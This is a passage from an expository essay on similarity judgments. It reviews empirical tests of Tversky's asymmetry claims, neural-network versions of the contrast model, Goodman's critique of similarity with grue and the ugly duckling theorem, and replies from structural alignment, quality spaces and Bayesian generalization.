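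Suppose the two Germanies have shared features with a total weight of 10 and distinctive features with a total weight of 10, while each total is 4 for Sri Lanka and Nepal. If people judge similarity by subtracting half the distinctive weight from the shared weight, the Germanies score 5 and the other pair scores 2. If they judge difference by subtracting half the shared weight from the distinctive weight, the scores are again 5 and 2, so the Germanies are both more similar and more different. If each pair had one fixed distance, the closer pair would have to be more similar and less different. To explain this result, a defender of the geometric view would have to let the distances change between the two questions.

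Aguilar and Medin found some support for the change of weights. They asked students to list the features they thought of while comparing things. Shared features made up 32% of the features listed when the students judged similarity and 19% when they judged difference.

### How well the asymmetries have held up

The same study is the main reason to doubt that ratings are reliably asymmetric. Aguilar and Medin found no asymmetry for animals or countries in their first experiment, but that could be due to chance. The statistics for Tversky's 154 raters imply an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation per person, and even in the original data only 15 of the 21 pairs differed in the predicted direction. A study of 84 people would fail to detect an effect of that size about four times in ten.

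The second experiment is harder to dismiss. It used 30 pairs of words and 261 students, about half of whom rated similarity. Among the raters who also listed features, the average rating was 5.06 when the more prominent item was the referent and 5.08 when it was the subject. Among those who only gave ratings, the averages were 4.54 and 4.60. Both differences are small and opposite to the predicted direction.

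The feature lists from this experiment nonetheless agreed with the focusing hypothesis. When students judged similarity, they listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent in 23 of 29 pairs. So the students treated the question as directional, and the first step of Tversky's explanation seems to have occurred, but it did not have the predicted effect on the ratings.

On average, 70% of students agreed on which item in a pair was more prominent, or salient, compared with 92% in the original study. The item they called more prominent was often not the one they preferred as referent. Some pairs, such as a stomach and a box, make strange comparisons in either order. These problems weaken the experiment as a test of the theory, but they also suggest that salience is not a single quantity that people can readily report.

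In the third experiment, Aguilar and Medin kept twelve pairs on which the measures of prominence agreed and had each person rate both directions, one right after the other. This time the average similarity rating was 4.22 with the prominent item as referent and 3.97 with the order reversed, and nine of the twelve pairs differed in the predicted direction. The ratings of difference shifted too, from 5.66 to 5.84. But people who get the same question twice with the names swapped may conclude that their answers are supposed to differ, so this experiment is weaker evidence of what people do when they meet a comparison once.

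They also repeated a 1996 experiment by Richard Catrambone and colleagues, which had found small asymmetries between familiar and unfamiliar countries. Using the same materials and procedure, they found a difference in the expected direction, but it was less than a tenth of a point and not reliable.

Aguilar and Medin discuss another possible source of asymmetry. The contrast model gives shared features the same weight in both directions, but "communist" may be more central to people's idea of China than to their idea of North Korea, and people may start from what is central to the referent. If communism is the main shared feature they consider in both directions, North Korea will seem more like China than the reverse. If people asked how similar China is to North Korea think instead of hostility to the United States, the asymmetry may disappear. This could explain the weak asymmetry in the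 ratings, but it doesn't explain why asking about size alone also produced no asymmetry.

Studies of colours and faces have found asymmetries in opposite directions. Epping and colleagues list results in which the poorer example of a category is more similar to the better one than vice versa, as Rosch found, and others in which it is less similar. In a study by Thad Polk and colleagues, how often people had seen a colour seemed to matter more than how good an example it was. The less frequent colour was more similar to the more frequent one than vice versa.

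In their own experiment, Epping and colleagues analysed ratings from 40 people for nine colours, which make 36 pairs. People saw one colour for a quarter of a second, then a second colour, and rated how different the two were on a scale from 0 to 7. Six pairs showed an asymmetry at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would give about two. Only two pairs remained after a correction for the number of tests. Two rough measures of a colour's salience, its purity and its contrast with the grey background, each had a correlation of 0.50 with the asymmetries, so each accounted for a quarter of the variation. Part of the effect may come from memory, because people were comparing a colour in view with one they had just seen.

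The strength of the human evidence for asymmetry varies greatly with the measure. People strongly prefer one word order to the other, and they make asymmetric errors with letters and signals. In ratings, the effect seems real in some conditions, but it is small and could easily go undetected in a new study. A model that gives symmetric ratings to a few pairs of countries may therefore be behaving much like people.

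### Concepts as sets of phrases

Hand-made feature lists are hard to come by for most concepts, and researchers have recently tried to get features from language models instead. Kaushik and Thompson's method, which treats each country as a set of phrase vectors, is one example. The measure they use, the largest distance from any phrase in X to its nearest phrase in Y, is the directed Hausdorff distance:

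d(X, Y) = max over x in X of [ min over y in Y of d(x, y) ]

This measure is close to an extreme form of the focusing hypothesis. Phrases that only Y has don't affect the distance from X to Y, just as β = 0 removes the referent's distinctive features from the contrast model. But the measure differs from the contrast model in two important ways. First, phrases that the countries share add nothing to their similarity, which is also a weakness of ordinary distances. Second, only the worst-matched phrase counts. In the earlier example, China has points at 1, 2 and 6, and North Korea has points at 1 and 2. Giving China another point at 5 would leave its distance to North Korea at 4, whereas in the contrast model an additional distinctive feature would lower the similarity.

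The formula is easy to apply in the wrong direction, as Kaushik and Thompson do in their example of a dog and an animal, where the features of "animal" contain those of "dog". They state that the distance from dog to animal is above zero and the distance from animal to dog is zero. Their equation gives the opposite result, since every point for "dog" has an exact match among the points for "animal", which makes the distance from dog to animal zero.

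In their experiment, each person used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how similar one country is to another for 19 pairs, and then rated differences. The pairs came from a list of 167 combinations in both orders, so each ordered pair received about 11 ratings. The directed distance predicted the asymmetries better than the softmax formula did, but with so few ratings, the asymmetry measured for any single pair is very noisy.

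The method also leaves out how much people know about each country, which is the main source of salience in Tversky's explanation. The model had 50 phrases for every country, as many for Luxembourg as for China, so any asymmetry has to come from how widely a country's phrases spread out. Letting the number of phrases vary with people's knowledge would test the feature theory better.

Kaushik and Thompson also looked for pairs that people rate as both similar and different. They combined the directed distance with a second measure, which takes the distance from each point of X to the farthest point of Y and keeps the smallest of these distances. They interpret the second measure as overlap, but it is also large for sets that lie far apart. For example, it is 100 for the sets {1, 2} and {101, 102}, which share no points. A regression of people's combined ratings on the combined measure had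 an R² of 0.965. That is surprisingly high for averages of about 11 ratings. One possible reason is that both quantities stay near 1, which would inflate R² if the regression had no intercept.

On the triangle inequality, their method's predictions correlated only slightly better with the human data (0.446) than the softmax formula's did (0.433).

### A contrast model that networks can learn

*Tversky Neural Networks*, by Moussa Doumbouya, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning, builds the contrast model into a network that learns the features during training. Networks learn by making small adjustments to their numbers, but a set either contains a feature or doesn't, so the paper represents both objects and features as vectors. An object has a feature if the dot product of their vectors is positive, and the size of the dot product is the strength of the feature in that object. An object's salience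 is the sum of the strengths of its features.

The network then needs a measure for each of the three sets. For shared features, it can use the product, the minimum or some average of the two strengths. For distinctive features, one option is to add up the strengths of the features that the first object has and the second lacks. Another is to add up the differences in strength for features that both objects have but the first has more strongly.

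Recall the toy vectors (3, 4) for North Korea and (8, 6) for China, whose cosine is 0.96 in both orders. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1). North Korea has these at strengths 3 and 4, and China at strengths 8 and 6. Taking the minimum for shared features gives 3 + 4 = 7. China exceeds North Korea by 5 and 2, so its distinctive weight is also 7, and North Korea's is 0. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

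- North Korea to China: 7 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 7 = 5.6
- China to North Korea: 7 − 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.4

However, the direction of the asymmetry depends on the features. Suppose the only feature is (−1, 1). North Korea has it at strength 1, and China lacks it because the dot product is −2. With the first option for distinctive features, the similarity of North Korea to China is −0.8, and that of China to North Korea is −0.2. The asymmetry has reversed, although the countries' vectors have not changed. Whether a trained network has human-like asymmetries therefore depends on which features it learns.

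The new layer replaces an ordinary linear layer, which scores an input by its dot product with each of a list of learned vectors. The Tversky layer treats these vectors as prototypes and scores the input by its similarity to each. A single Tversky layer can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which a single linear layer cannot, but it doesn't always learn to do so. *Tversky Neural Networks* trained 12,960 small networks on this problem under different settings, and the best combination of set measures succeeded in 53% of runs.

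The larger tests used ResNet-50, an image classifier, on photographs of bird species (the NABirds dataset), and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on newspaper text. The score for GPT-2 is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. The results changed between the paper's first version in 2025 and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The *Tversky Neural Networks* poster confirms the published results for training from scratch. The other published figures below come from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, which agrees with the poster where the two overlap. Each entry gives the ordinary layer first and the Tversky layer second.

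| Task and training | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, only the last layer trained | 36.0%, 44.9% | 40.25%, 38.73% |
| Birds, whole pretrained network trained | 83.6%, 83.7% | 82.37%, 82.96% |
| Birds, trained from scratch | 61.3%, 65.7% | 62.84%, 65.20% |
| GPT-2 from scratch, tied prototypes | 136.04, 125.86 | 112.81, 103.99 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned, tied prototypes | 19.99, 20.46 | 18.31, 18.62 |

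The most striking gain in the first version of *Tversky Neural Networks*, from 36.0% to 44.9% with the rest of the network frozen, is a small loss in the later version, whose abstract instead reports the 2.36-point gain from training from scratch. GPT-2 trained from scratch still improves with the Tversky layer, and it has 81 million parameters instead of 124 million, largely because several layers share one set of features. When a pretrained GPT-2 is fine-tuned with tied prototypes, meaning that the prototypes are the model's own word embeddings, the Tversky layer does slightly worse than the ordinary layer in both versions. One likely reason is that the Tversky layer's features start from random values, while the ordinary model is already extensively trained. On handwritten digits, the published results for training from scratch are nearly identical, at 99.54% and 99.56%.

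These scores don't show whether the networks compare things as people do. The layer is non-linear, and in some tests it has more parameters than the one it replaces, so it could perform better for reasons unrelated to asymmetry. The first version of *Tversky Neural Networks* does report that α was greater than β in trained networks, as the focusing hypothesis requires, and illustrates this with one training run of the bird classifier. It also reports that learned prototypes were more salient than individual examples. Together, these two results would make an example more similar to its prototype than the prototype is to the example, which agrees with Rosch's findings.

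The values of α and β are weaker evidence than they seem, because a classifier only ever compares in one direction. If the weights of features add up, the similarity of an image a to a prototype p is

S(a, p) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩P) − αf(A) − βf(P)

The term αf(A) is the same for every prototype, so it can't affect which one scores highest. Raising α by 0.5 and lowering θ by 0.5 would leave every classification unchanged, even if α went from less than β to greater than β. The cancellation is incomplete in the actual networks because they measure shared features by a product or an average of strengths. Even so, training favors whatever values separate the bird species, and it doesn't compare S(a, p) with S(p, a). To find out whether a network has the human asymmetries, one would have to compute its similarity for the same pairs in both orders and compare the differences with those in people's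 ratings.

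## Goodman's argument that similarity explains nothing by itself

The geometric view requires the psychologist to choose attention weights, and Tversky's feature view requires a list of features with a weight for each. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the explanation lies in choices of this kind and that similarity adds nothing to them. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay he included in a 1972 collection, he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He was criticizing philosophers who used likeness to explain other things, and he wrote before Tversky published the contrast model. But if his argument is right, it applies to anyone who says that a person or a model treats a new case in some way because it resembles an old one.

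### The seven strictures

Each stricture, or criticism, denies that similarity can do a particular job:

1. It doesn't make one thing a picture of another. A dime looks just like another dime but isn't a picture of it.
2. It doesn't settle which marks are the same letter. An "a" looks more like a "d" than like an "A".
3. It doesn't settle whether two concerts are performances of the same symphony, or whether two trials repeat the same experiment. The score settles the first question and the theory under test settles the second.
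4. It doesn't explain metaphor. Every sound is like soft materials in some way, so likeness can't be the reason for calling only some sounds soft.
5. It doesn't account for predictions, or for inductive practice in general.
6. Likeness between pairs of things doesn't define the qualities they have.
7. It isn't the same as having characteristics in common, and counting those characteristics doesn't measure it.

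The sixth stricture matters to anyone who works with tables of pairwise similarities. Goodman imagined three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares exactly one colour, but no colour appears on all three. Three other discs could be red and blue, red and yellow, and red and green. Each pair again shares exactly one colour, but red appears on all three. Both sets have the same table of similarities, so you can't tell from the table whether all three discs have a colour in common.

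### The dilemma

The general argument, which runs through several of the strictures, turns on the respect in which two things are alike, meaning the property or relation that makes them so. It can be set out in six steps:

1. A claim that A is like B either comes with a respect, stated or understood, or it doesn't.
2. Any two things share some property.
3. So without a respect, "A is like B" is true of every pair and tells us nothing.
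4. To say that A and B are alike in having property P is just to say that A has P and B has P.
5. So with a respect, the word "like" adds nothing.
6. So similarity by itself explains nothing. Either the claim is empty, or P does the work.

Premise 2 is hard to deny if any truth about a thing counts as a property. North Korea and a teaspoon both weigh more than a gram, and both are less than a light year from the Moon. *Similarity* (2010), a blog post about classification in science, quotes a dialogue by Plato in which Protagoras makes the same point. He says that even white resembles black in some way, but adds that it isn't fair to call things alike because of one small likeness. Many readers will want to make that objection to Goodman, and he answers it in his seventh stricture.

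Step 3 doesn't make everyday talk about similarity meaningless, because speakers usually know which respect they have in mind. Goodman accepted this and compared similarity with motion. "The train is moving" is incomplete until we assume a frame of reference, normally the ground. Once we add the frame, the statement is complete, and we still need the word "moving". But once we name the respect in which two things are alike, we no longer need the word "alike". Instead of saying that two marks are alike in being instances of the letter "a", we could just say that both are "a"s.

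Premise 4 seems to me the weakest for a reason that concerns degrees.

Goodman's argument fits properties that a thing either has or lacks, but "Tuesday and Wednesday were similar in temperature" doesn't mean that both days had the same temperature. Even with the respect specified, "similar" adds that the two values were close. Goodman discussed a case of this kind when he asked whether middle C (262 hertz) is more like the D next to it (294 hertz) or the C an octave higher (523 hertz). The D is closer in frequency, but notes an octave apart also sound alike, so specifying "pitch" doesn't settle the comparison. Once someone specifies frequency, "closer in frequency" can replace "more similar", and the word is again unnecessary. But the replacement is now a distance, which Shepard's law requires, instead of a shared property.

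Judging overall likeness also requires deciding how much each property matters. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their owners and destinations. Which bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them. It can also depend on what that person wants at the moment. For example, one glass might hold water, a second hydrochloric acid, and a third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more similar.

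### The ugly duckling theorem

Protagoras's reply suggests a way to avoid weights, which is to say that things are more alike the more properties they share. Goodman answered that any two things share equally many. For the purposes of counting, he treated a property as a class, the group of things that have it. Suppose that the world contains only two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. Three objects allow eight groupings:

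- with no members: { }
- with one member: {A}, {B}, {D}
- with two members: {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D}
- with three members: {A, B, D}

The two swans appear together in exactly two of these groupings, {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Swan A and the duckling also appear together in two, {A, D} and {A, B, D}, and so do swan B and the duckling. With n objects, every pair appears together in 2^(n−2) groupings, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out. For ten objects, that is 256 of 1,024.

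Tversky's formulas still make every pair of birds equally similar if every grouping counts as a feature of equal weight. Each bird belongs to four groupings, shares two of them with any other bird, and has two that the other bird lacks. The ratio model with α = β = 1 gives 2 / (2 + 2 + 2) = 1/3 for every pair. The contrast model with the earlier values (θ = 1, α = 0.8, β = 0.2) gives 2 − 1.6 − 0.4 = 0 for every pair in either order. There are no asymmetries because all the birds are equally salient.

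One might object that {A, D} is merely a list and that nobody would call it a property. The physicist Satosi Watanabe, who named the theorem after Andersen's story in 1969, avoided this objection by starting from ordinary predicates. Let swan A be white and big, swan B white and small, and the duckling grey and small. If only colour and size count, A and the duckling have nothing in common. But we can use "white" and "big" to define a further predicate, "matched", which applies to anything that is white and big or grey and small. Swan A and the duckling are both matched, and swan B isn't. The number of points on which two birds agree then depends on which predicates we count:

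| Predicates counted | A and B | A and D | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and size | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour and matching | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Size and matching | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Watanabe proved that the pattern in the last row is general. If we count every predicate that "and", "or" and "not" can produce, all pairs of distinguishable things are equally alike. "Matched" looks contrived because we defined it from colour and size, but someone who started with "white" and "matched" could define "big" as "white and matched, or grey and unmatched". We have no logical reason to prefer one starting point to the other.

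Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, examines how to escape the conclusion. One option is to count shared properties as before but recognize fewer of them. If we leave out only the properties that nothing has, every pair still scores 1/3. If we keep only the most specific ones ("white and big", "white and small", "grey and small"), each bird has one property that no other bird has, so every pair scores 0. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed something in between, which allows properties such as "white and big" but not "white or big". Blumson argues that this fails as well, because "white" is logically equivalent to "white, or white and big". That makes "white" an "or" property too, so it is ruled out, and each thing again has only one property.

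Blumson's solution is to give properties different weights, as Tversky's function f does. He proposes some rules for these weights, such as that "red and square" must weigh at least as much as "red", and that "red or orange" may weigh more than "yellow or purple". These rules narrow the choice of weights without fully determining it. If all equally specific predicates had the same weight, every pair would again be equally similar. So "big" has to weigh more than "matched", although each covers two of the four combinations of colour and size. Blumson leaves open whether this difference in weight comes from human interest, as Goodman thought, or from the structure of nature, as David Lewis thought.

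### Grue and the problem of induction

The fifth stricture applies the same reasoning to prediction. Philosophers have long worried that induction relies on an assumption nobody can justify, that the future will resemble the past. Goodman argued that whatever happens will resemble the past in some way, so the difficulty is to say in which way.

He illustrated this with points on a graph, and an equation shows how far the difficulty goes. Suppose that three measurements gave the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and that the next measurement is at x = 4. A straight line predicts 4. But the curve

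y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

also passes through all three points, whatever the value of c, because the product is zero at each of them. At x = 4 it predicts 4 + 6c, which is 10 if c is 1 and −2 if c is −1. With a suitable c it predicts any number at all, so every possible next measurement continues some pattern in the data.

Goodman had already made it harder to reply that the straight line is simpler when he invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in the 1950s. The definition uses a chosen future date, such as the start of 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then, so nothing has to change colour to be grue.

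Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Either way, it will resemble the earlier emeralds, in being green if it is green and in being grue if it is blue. Examining another thousand emeralds before 2030 wouldn't help, because each green one would support both generalizations.

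Whether "grue" or "green" mentions a date depends on which words people start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise". The same symmetry holds between "big" and "matched". If all stones are either green or blue, a stone is grue when it is both green and examined before 2030, or neither, just as a bird is matched when it is both white and big, or neither. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both cases.

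Goodman answered that "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. He called this entrenchment. It depends on the history of a word, not on any prior likeness among emeralds. In his essay on similarity, he therefore suggested that our inductive practice may give us our standards of similarity, which reverses the usual explanation.

### What follows for explanations of generalization

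The argument does show that similarity requires weights or respects, and learning requires them too. In Shepard's example, an animal has eaten a nourishing berry. If there are three berries, and the animal thinks all eight groupings are equally likely to be the nourishing kind, then four groupings include the berry it ate, and two of those four include the second berry. The chance that the second berry is nourishing is therefore 1/2, the same as before the meal. This is also true of the third berry, so the animal has learned nothing about either. Shepard's theory avoids this result because it doesn't treat all groupings as equally likely.

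Blumson quotes a stronger conclusion from James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who call it hopeless to classify organisms by overall similarity, since a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike if every characteristic counts. Biologists had tried something close to this in the 1960s and 1970s, when the school of numerical taxonomy hoped that computers could sort organisms without relying on any theory. *Similarity* reports that different choices of variables produced different groups. The cut-off for belonging to a group was also arbitrary, with bacteriologists tending to use 70% similarity and other biologists anything from 90% to 99%. The attempt to do without theory failed, but the same methods became standard tools for comparing gene sequences, where it is clear in what respect things are being compared.

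Similarity can help explain how people or models generalize if the weights can be found without looking at the generalizations themselves. Suppose a child calls a whale a fish, and this remark is our only evidence that the child finds whales similar to fish. Using the similarity to explain the remark would be circular. Nosofsky avoided this problem by estimating similarities from one task and using them to predict errors in another. The predictions could turn out wrong, so the explanation isn't empty. Psychologists have generally replied to Goodman in this way, by looking for the weights in the person who makes the comparison.

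Researchers can take the same approach with a trained model by measuring the distances between its vectors in advance. If the distances predict the model's answers, they partly explain those answers, though one would still want to know why training produced those distances. Experiments are needed to determine whether people's or models' weights are stable enough for such predictions.

Goodman doubted measurements of this kind. He argued that psychologists' maps of colours and tones create a standard of similarity more than they reflect one, because nobody can say which everyday conditions the laboratory is supposed to match. This objection is fair for a map based on a single task, but it is weaker when a map made from one task predicts what people do in another, since the first experiment is unlikely to have created the second result.

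## The view that the comparer fixes what counts as similar

Goodman's argument allows similarity to be used in explanations if someone can say where the weights come from. One proposal is that people find them while comparing two things. Other writers think that evolution and experience give each creature a space in which some qualities lie closer together than others. A Bayesian proposal derives the weights from what a learner expects about hidden properties, such as whether a berry is nourishing. On each of these views, the weights belong to the person, animal or machine making the comparison.

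### Respects that come from the comparison

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, agree with Goodman that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary. They suggest that people asked "how similar are X and Y?" instead answer "how are X and Y similar?" People search for what the two have in common, and what they notice about one item guides what they look for in the other. If so, an item's features are partly settled during the comparison.

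They tested this with drawings that people can read in two ways. One shape had three clear prongs and a bump at the side that could be a fourth prong or part of the base. Each of 24 students saw it next to a shape with exactly three prongs or one with exactly four, then typed in what the pair had in common and how they differed. Across 17 such drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions per drawing fitted the reading suggested by the shape beside it, and 4.86 fitted the other.

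The bias also appeared when people listed differences (7.20 against 4.76), for instance when someone wrote that the ambiguous shape's fourth prong was bent. This suggests that people weren't just picking whichever reading gave them a shared feature to write down. With four drawings that had only one reading, the pattern reversed, and people mostly mentioned what set the drawing apart from its partner. Medin and colleagues concede that the main result could be an ordinary effect of context, like the way a shape halfway between A and H looks like an A between C and T. The experiment shows that a drawing's partner can change which features people see in it, but it doesn't show that the act of comparing causes the change.

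A second experiment tested whether the direction of a comparison affects which shared features people list. Thirty-six students rated the similarity of 17 pairs of words, with half the students seeing each pair in each order, and listed what the subject had in common with the referent. Two judges then decided whether each shared feature was more typical of one of the items. Where the judges agreed, 368 features were more typical of the referent and 312 of the subject. For example, students were more likely to mention farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. The instructions had told students to consider the referent first, which would encourage this result, but a follow-up without that instruction found the same bias.

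The ratings from this experiment are less convincing. England was rated more similar to the United States (12.84 on a 20-point scale) than the reverse (11.40), as Tversky's theory predicts. But China was rated more similar to Korea than the reverse, and Russia more similar to Poland, which contradicts the theory if the larger country is more salient. The average gap between the two orders was 0.96 points, about the size that Tversky and Gati had found. However, that average ignores the sign of each gap, so chance alone would make it positive. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 4 points, groups of 18 would produce an average gap of about 1.1 points with no real asymmetry. So the direction of comparison seems to affect which shared features come to mind, as Aguilar and Medin later suggested, but these ratings don't show that it affects judged similarity.

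In the third experiment, 63 students rated words on a scale from 1 to 9, either in separate pairs or with three words in view at once:

| Pair | Rated separately | Rated together |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Black and red | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Sunrise and sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Sunrise and sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |

When black and white appear alone, people notice that they are opposites. With red in view, it also matters that both lie on the scale of greys. People's habit of using the whole rating scale can't explain the change, because it would have pushed the ratings of the two pairs further apart.

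The same experiment included metaphors, such as skin and bark (both outer coverings), with hair as the third word. Medin and colleagues expected the metaphorical pairs to seem less similar when all three words were shown together. On average those pairs hardly changed (4.4 to 4.5), while the ordinary pairs, such as skin and hair, rose from 5.0 to 5.8. Medin and colleagues explained this afterwards and admitted that they had not expected the exact pattern. This matters because the reply to Goodman requires the choice of respects to be predictable as well as orderly in hindsight.

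### Structural alignment

Medin and colleagues argue more convincingly that feature lists leave out a step. Before counting matches, the comparer has to decide which part of one thing goes with which part of the other. The psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues call this step structural alignment. Suppose one man wears a striped shirt and checked trousers, and another wears a checked shirt and striped trousers. "Striped" and "checked" appear on both men's feature lists, but whether they count as matches depends on whether we compare shirt with shirt or stripes with stripes.

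Alignment relies on the difference between attributes, which belong to one thing ("is red"), and relations, which connect two or more ("is larger than"). Gentner and Medina (1998), in *Similarity and the development of rules*, give two rules for alignment: each element may correspond to at most one element on the other side, and if two relations correspond, the things they connect must correspond too. They add that people prefer to match systems of connected relations over the same number of isolated ones.

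A computer program called the structure-mapping engine does this in stages. One picture might show a woman receiving something from a man, and another might show a woman giving something to a squirrel.

1. The program finds every local match, however inconsistent. It matches woman with woman and giving with giving.
2. It groups the matches into consistent clusters. If the two acts of giving correspond, the man must go with the woman who gives, and the woman who receives must go with the squirrel. The match between the two women then has to go.
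3. It merges compatible clusters into one or a few overall readings and scores them, with extra credit for deep systems of relations.

Finally, the program lists facts that are connected to the shared structure on one side and may also hold on the other. It works without advance knowledge of the comparison's purpose. This helps answer Goodman's objection, because nobody has to specify the respect in which the two things are similar.

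Arthur Markman and Gentner used pictures like these to test whether people align scenes when they judge similarity. They pointed to the woman who receives in one scene and asked people what went with her in the other. People who had first rated how similar the scenes were chose the squirrel far more often than people who had not. Extra time looking at the pictures did not explain the difference.

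Alignment is also a problem for theories that add up separate feature weights. Robert Goldstone, Medin and Gentner found that an extra shared relation raised similarity more when two figures already shared relations, and an extra shared attribute raised it more when they already shared attributes. People might have been guessing which kind of likeness the experimenter wanted, but either way, a feature's weight depended on what else the figures shared.

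Goodman held that a claim of likeness tells us nothing unless the respect is stated or understood. But in an example from Medin and colleagues, the listener works out the respects from the comparison itself. They imagine someone who doesn't know what a quagga is and hears that quaggas are similar to zebras. They suspect this person would be fairly confident that quaggas have hooves and less sure about stripes, because hooves belong to a connected set of facts about zebras. They had no data on this, but the example is plausible.

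Goodman could reply that these respects are "understood", which his argument allows, and that the listener's knowledge of zebras supplies them. Medin and colleagues partly agree, granting that goals, theories and beliefs provide the explanation to the extent that they fix similarity. Gentner and Medina clarify the remaining disagreement by distinguishing similarity as the process of comparing from similarity as its product, the degree of likeness. Goodman was criticizing the product. The experiments make a good case that the process explains some of what people notice and infer, which is compatible with most of what he said about the product.

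### Quality spaces

A comparison has to start from some representation of the two things. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that creatures must have standards of similarity before they learn anything, because they could not form habits without a "prior spacing of qualities". In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Similarly, the animal in the example of the three berries learned nothing from its meal because it treated every grouping as equally likely.

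Quine did not think that logic justified this spacing. *Language and the career of similarity* (Gentner and Rattermann, 1991) quotes Quine as saying that "the brute irrationality of our sense of similarity" gives little reason to expect that sense to match the world. Quine used natural selection to explain why predictions based on it still succeed, in a passage included in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012). Quine added that people's standards of similarity change as they mature and that science eventually replaces them with its own. For example, zoologists group whales with cows, even though whales look like fish.

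Natural selection can explain why our standards of similarity fitted past environments, but it can't show that expecting green rather than grue will keep working. Until 2030, an animal that expected new emeralds to be grue would do exactly as well as one that expected them to be green.

Peter Gärdenfors turned the idea of quality spaces into a theory of concepts in 2000. In his theory, people have many spaces (for colour, taste, shape and so on), and the context determines which ones they use and how much each dimension counts. A property is a region of a space. Natural properties are convex regions, so anything between two members is also a member. One way to get such regions is to assign every point to its nearest prototype. If typical red is at 0 on a scale of hue and typical orange is at 4, the border between them is at 2.

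This answers the step in Goodman's argument that equates likeness with a shared property. Hues at 1.9 and 2.1 are very close, but one is red and the other orange. Hues at 0.1 and 1.9 are much further apart, but both are red. "Alike in colour" therefore can't simply mean "both red". Here distances define the properties, whereas Goodman expected properties to define likeness.

The theory also seems to exclude grue. Suppose we plot colour against the date on which someone first examines a stone. A green stone examined in 2029 and a blue one examined in 2031 are both grue, but the point halfway between them is a blue-green stone examined in 2030, which isn't grue. So grue is not convex. However, we could redraw the map with green and blue swapped from 2030 onwards, and then grue would be convex and green would not. We can choose between the maps only by using facts about the creature, such as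 which stones it confuses, and not by geometry alone.

In 2011, Lieven Decock and Igor Douven drew on the work of Gärdenfors and Tversky to defend similarity against Goodman. They accept that similarity varies with context, and give each context its own similarity scale. Asking how similar b is to a, instead of how similar a is to b, may change the context and therefore the scale. The two answers can then differ even though each scale is symmetric. Decock and Douven also reject the count of shared properties behind the ugly duckling theorem, because it treats every class of things as a property. Only some classes matter in any given context, and they see no reason in principle why a theory couldn't identify which.

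That shows such a theory is possible but doesn't supply one. If every question can have its own scale, the scales can fit any set of ratings, as can attention weights that change with every question. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) agrees with Goodman and argues that there are only "relevant kinds", which people inherit by habit or devise for a purpose. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both make the selection depend on the user's situation.

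Rudolf Carnap had hoped to define properties as the largest groups whose members all resemble one another. Goodman's three discs pose a problem for this definition. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. By Carnap's rule, they still share a property. Decock and Douven, drawing on work by Hannes Leitgeb, reply that this is a mistake only for someone who already has a list of colours, and that if similarity comes first, no such list exists yet. The reply is sound, but anyone who can see the discs already has such a list.

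Gärdenfors also differs from Tversky in taking similarity as basic. Tversky in effect explains it in terms of identity, since two things share a feature when both have the very same feature. Decock and Douven argue in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared* that this difference is no reason to prefer Tversky's account.

### Similarity from Bayesian generalization

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths reversed the usual order of explanation in 2001. Psychologists had mostly used similarity to explain generalization, whereas they proposed that similarity depends, at least in part, on generalization, for which they extended Shepard's theory. A learner finds that x has some hidden property C and wants to know whether y has it too. The learner considers a list of hypotheses, each of which is a group of things that might be the ones with the property. The groups can be regions of a space, as with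 Shepard's berries, but they can also be "multiples of ten" or "communist states". The answer is the total probability of the groups that contain y:

P(y has C | x) = Σ P(h | x), summed over every group h that contains y

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each group once the learner has seen x. For groups that contain x,

P(h | x) ∝ P(h) / |h|

and for all others it is zero. Here P(h) is the group's prior probability and |h| is the number of its members. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call the division by |h| the size principle. It follows from assuming that x is a random pick from the things that have the property, because each member of a small group is more likely to be the one picked.

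Suppose the learner considers four groups with equal priors: the five communist states (weight 1/5), the two Koreas (1/2), the two countries with over a billion people (1/2), and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (1/5).

- From North Korea to China: North Korea belongs to the first two groups, and China shares only the first, so the probability is 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29.
- From China to North Korea: China belongs to three groups, and North Korea shares only one of them, so the probability is 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22.

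A fact about China is less likely to extend to North Korea than a fact about North Korea is to extend to China, because more things are true only of China, and the fact could be due to any of them.

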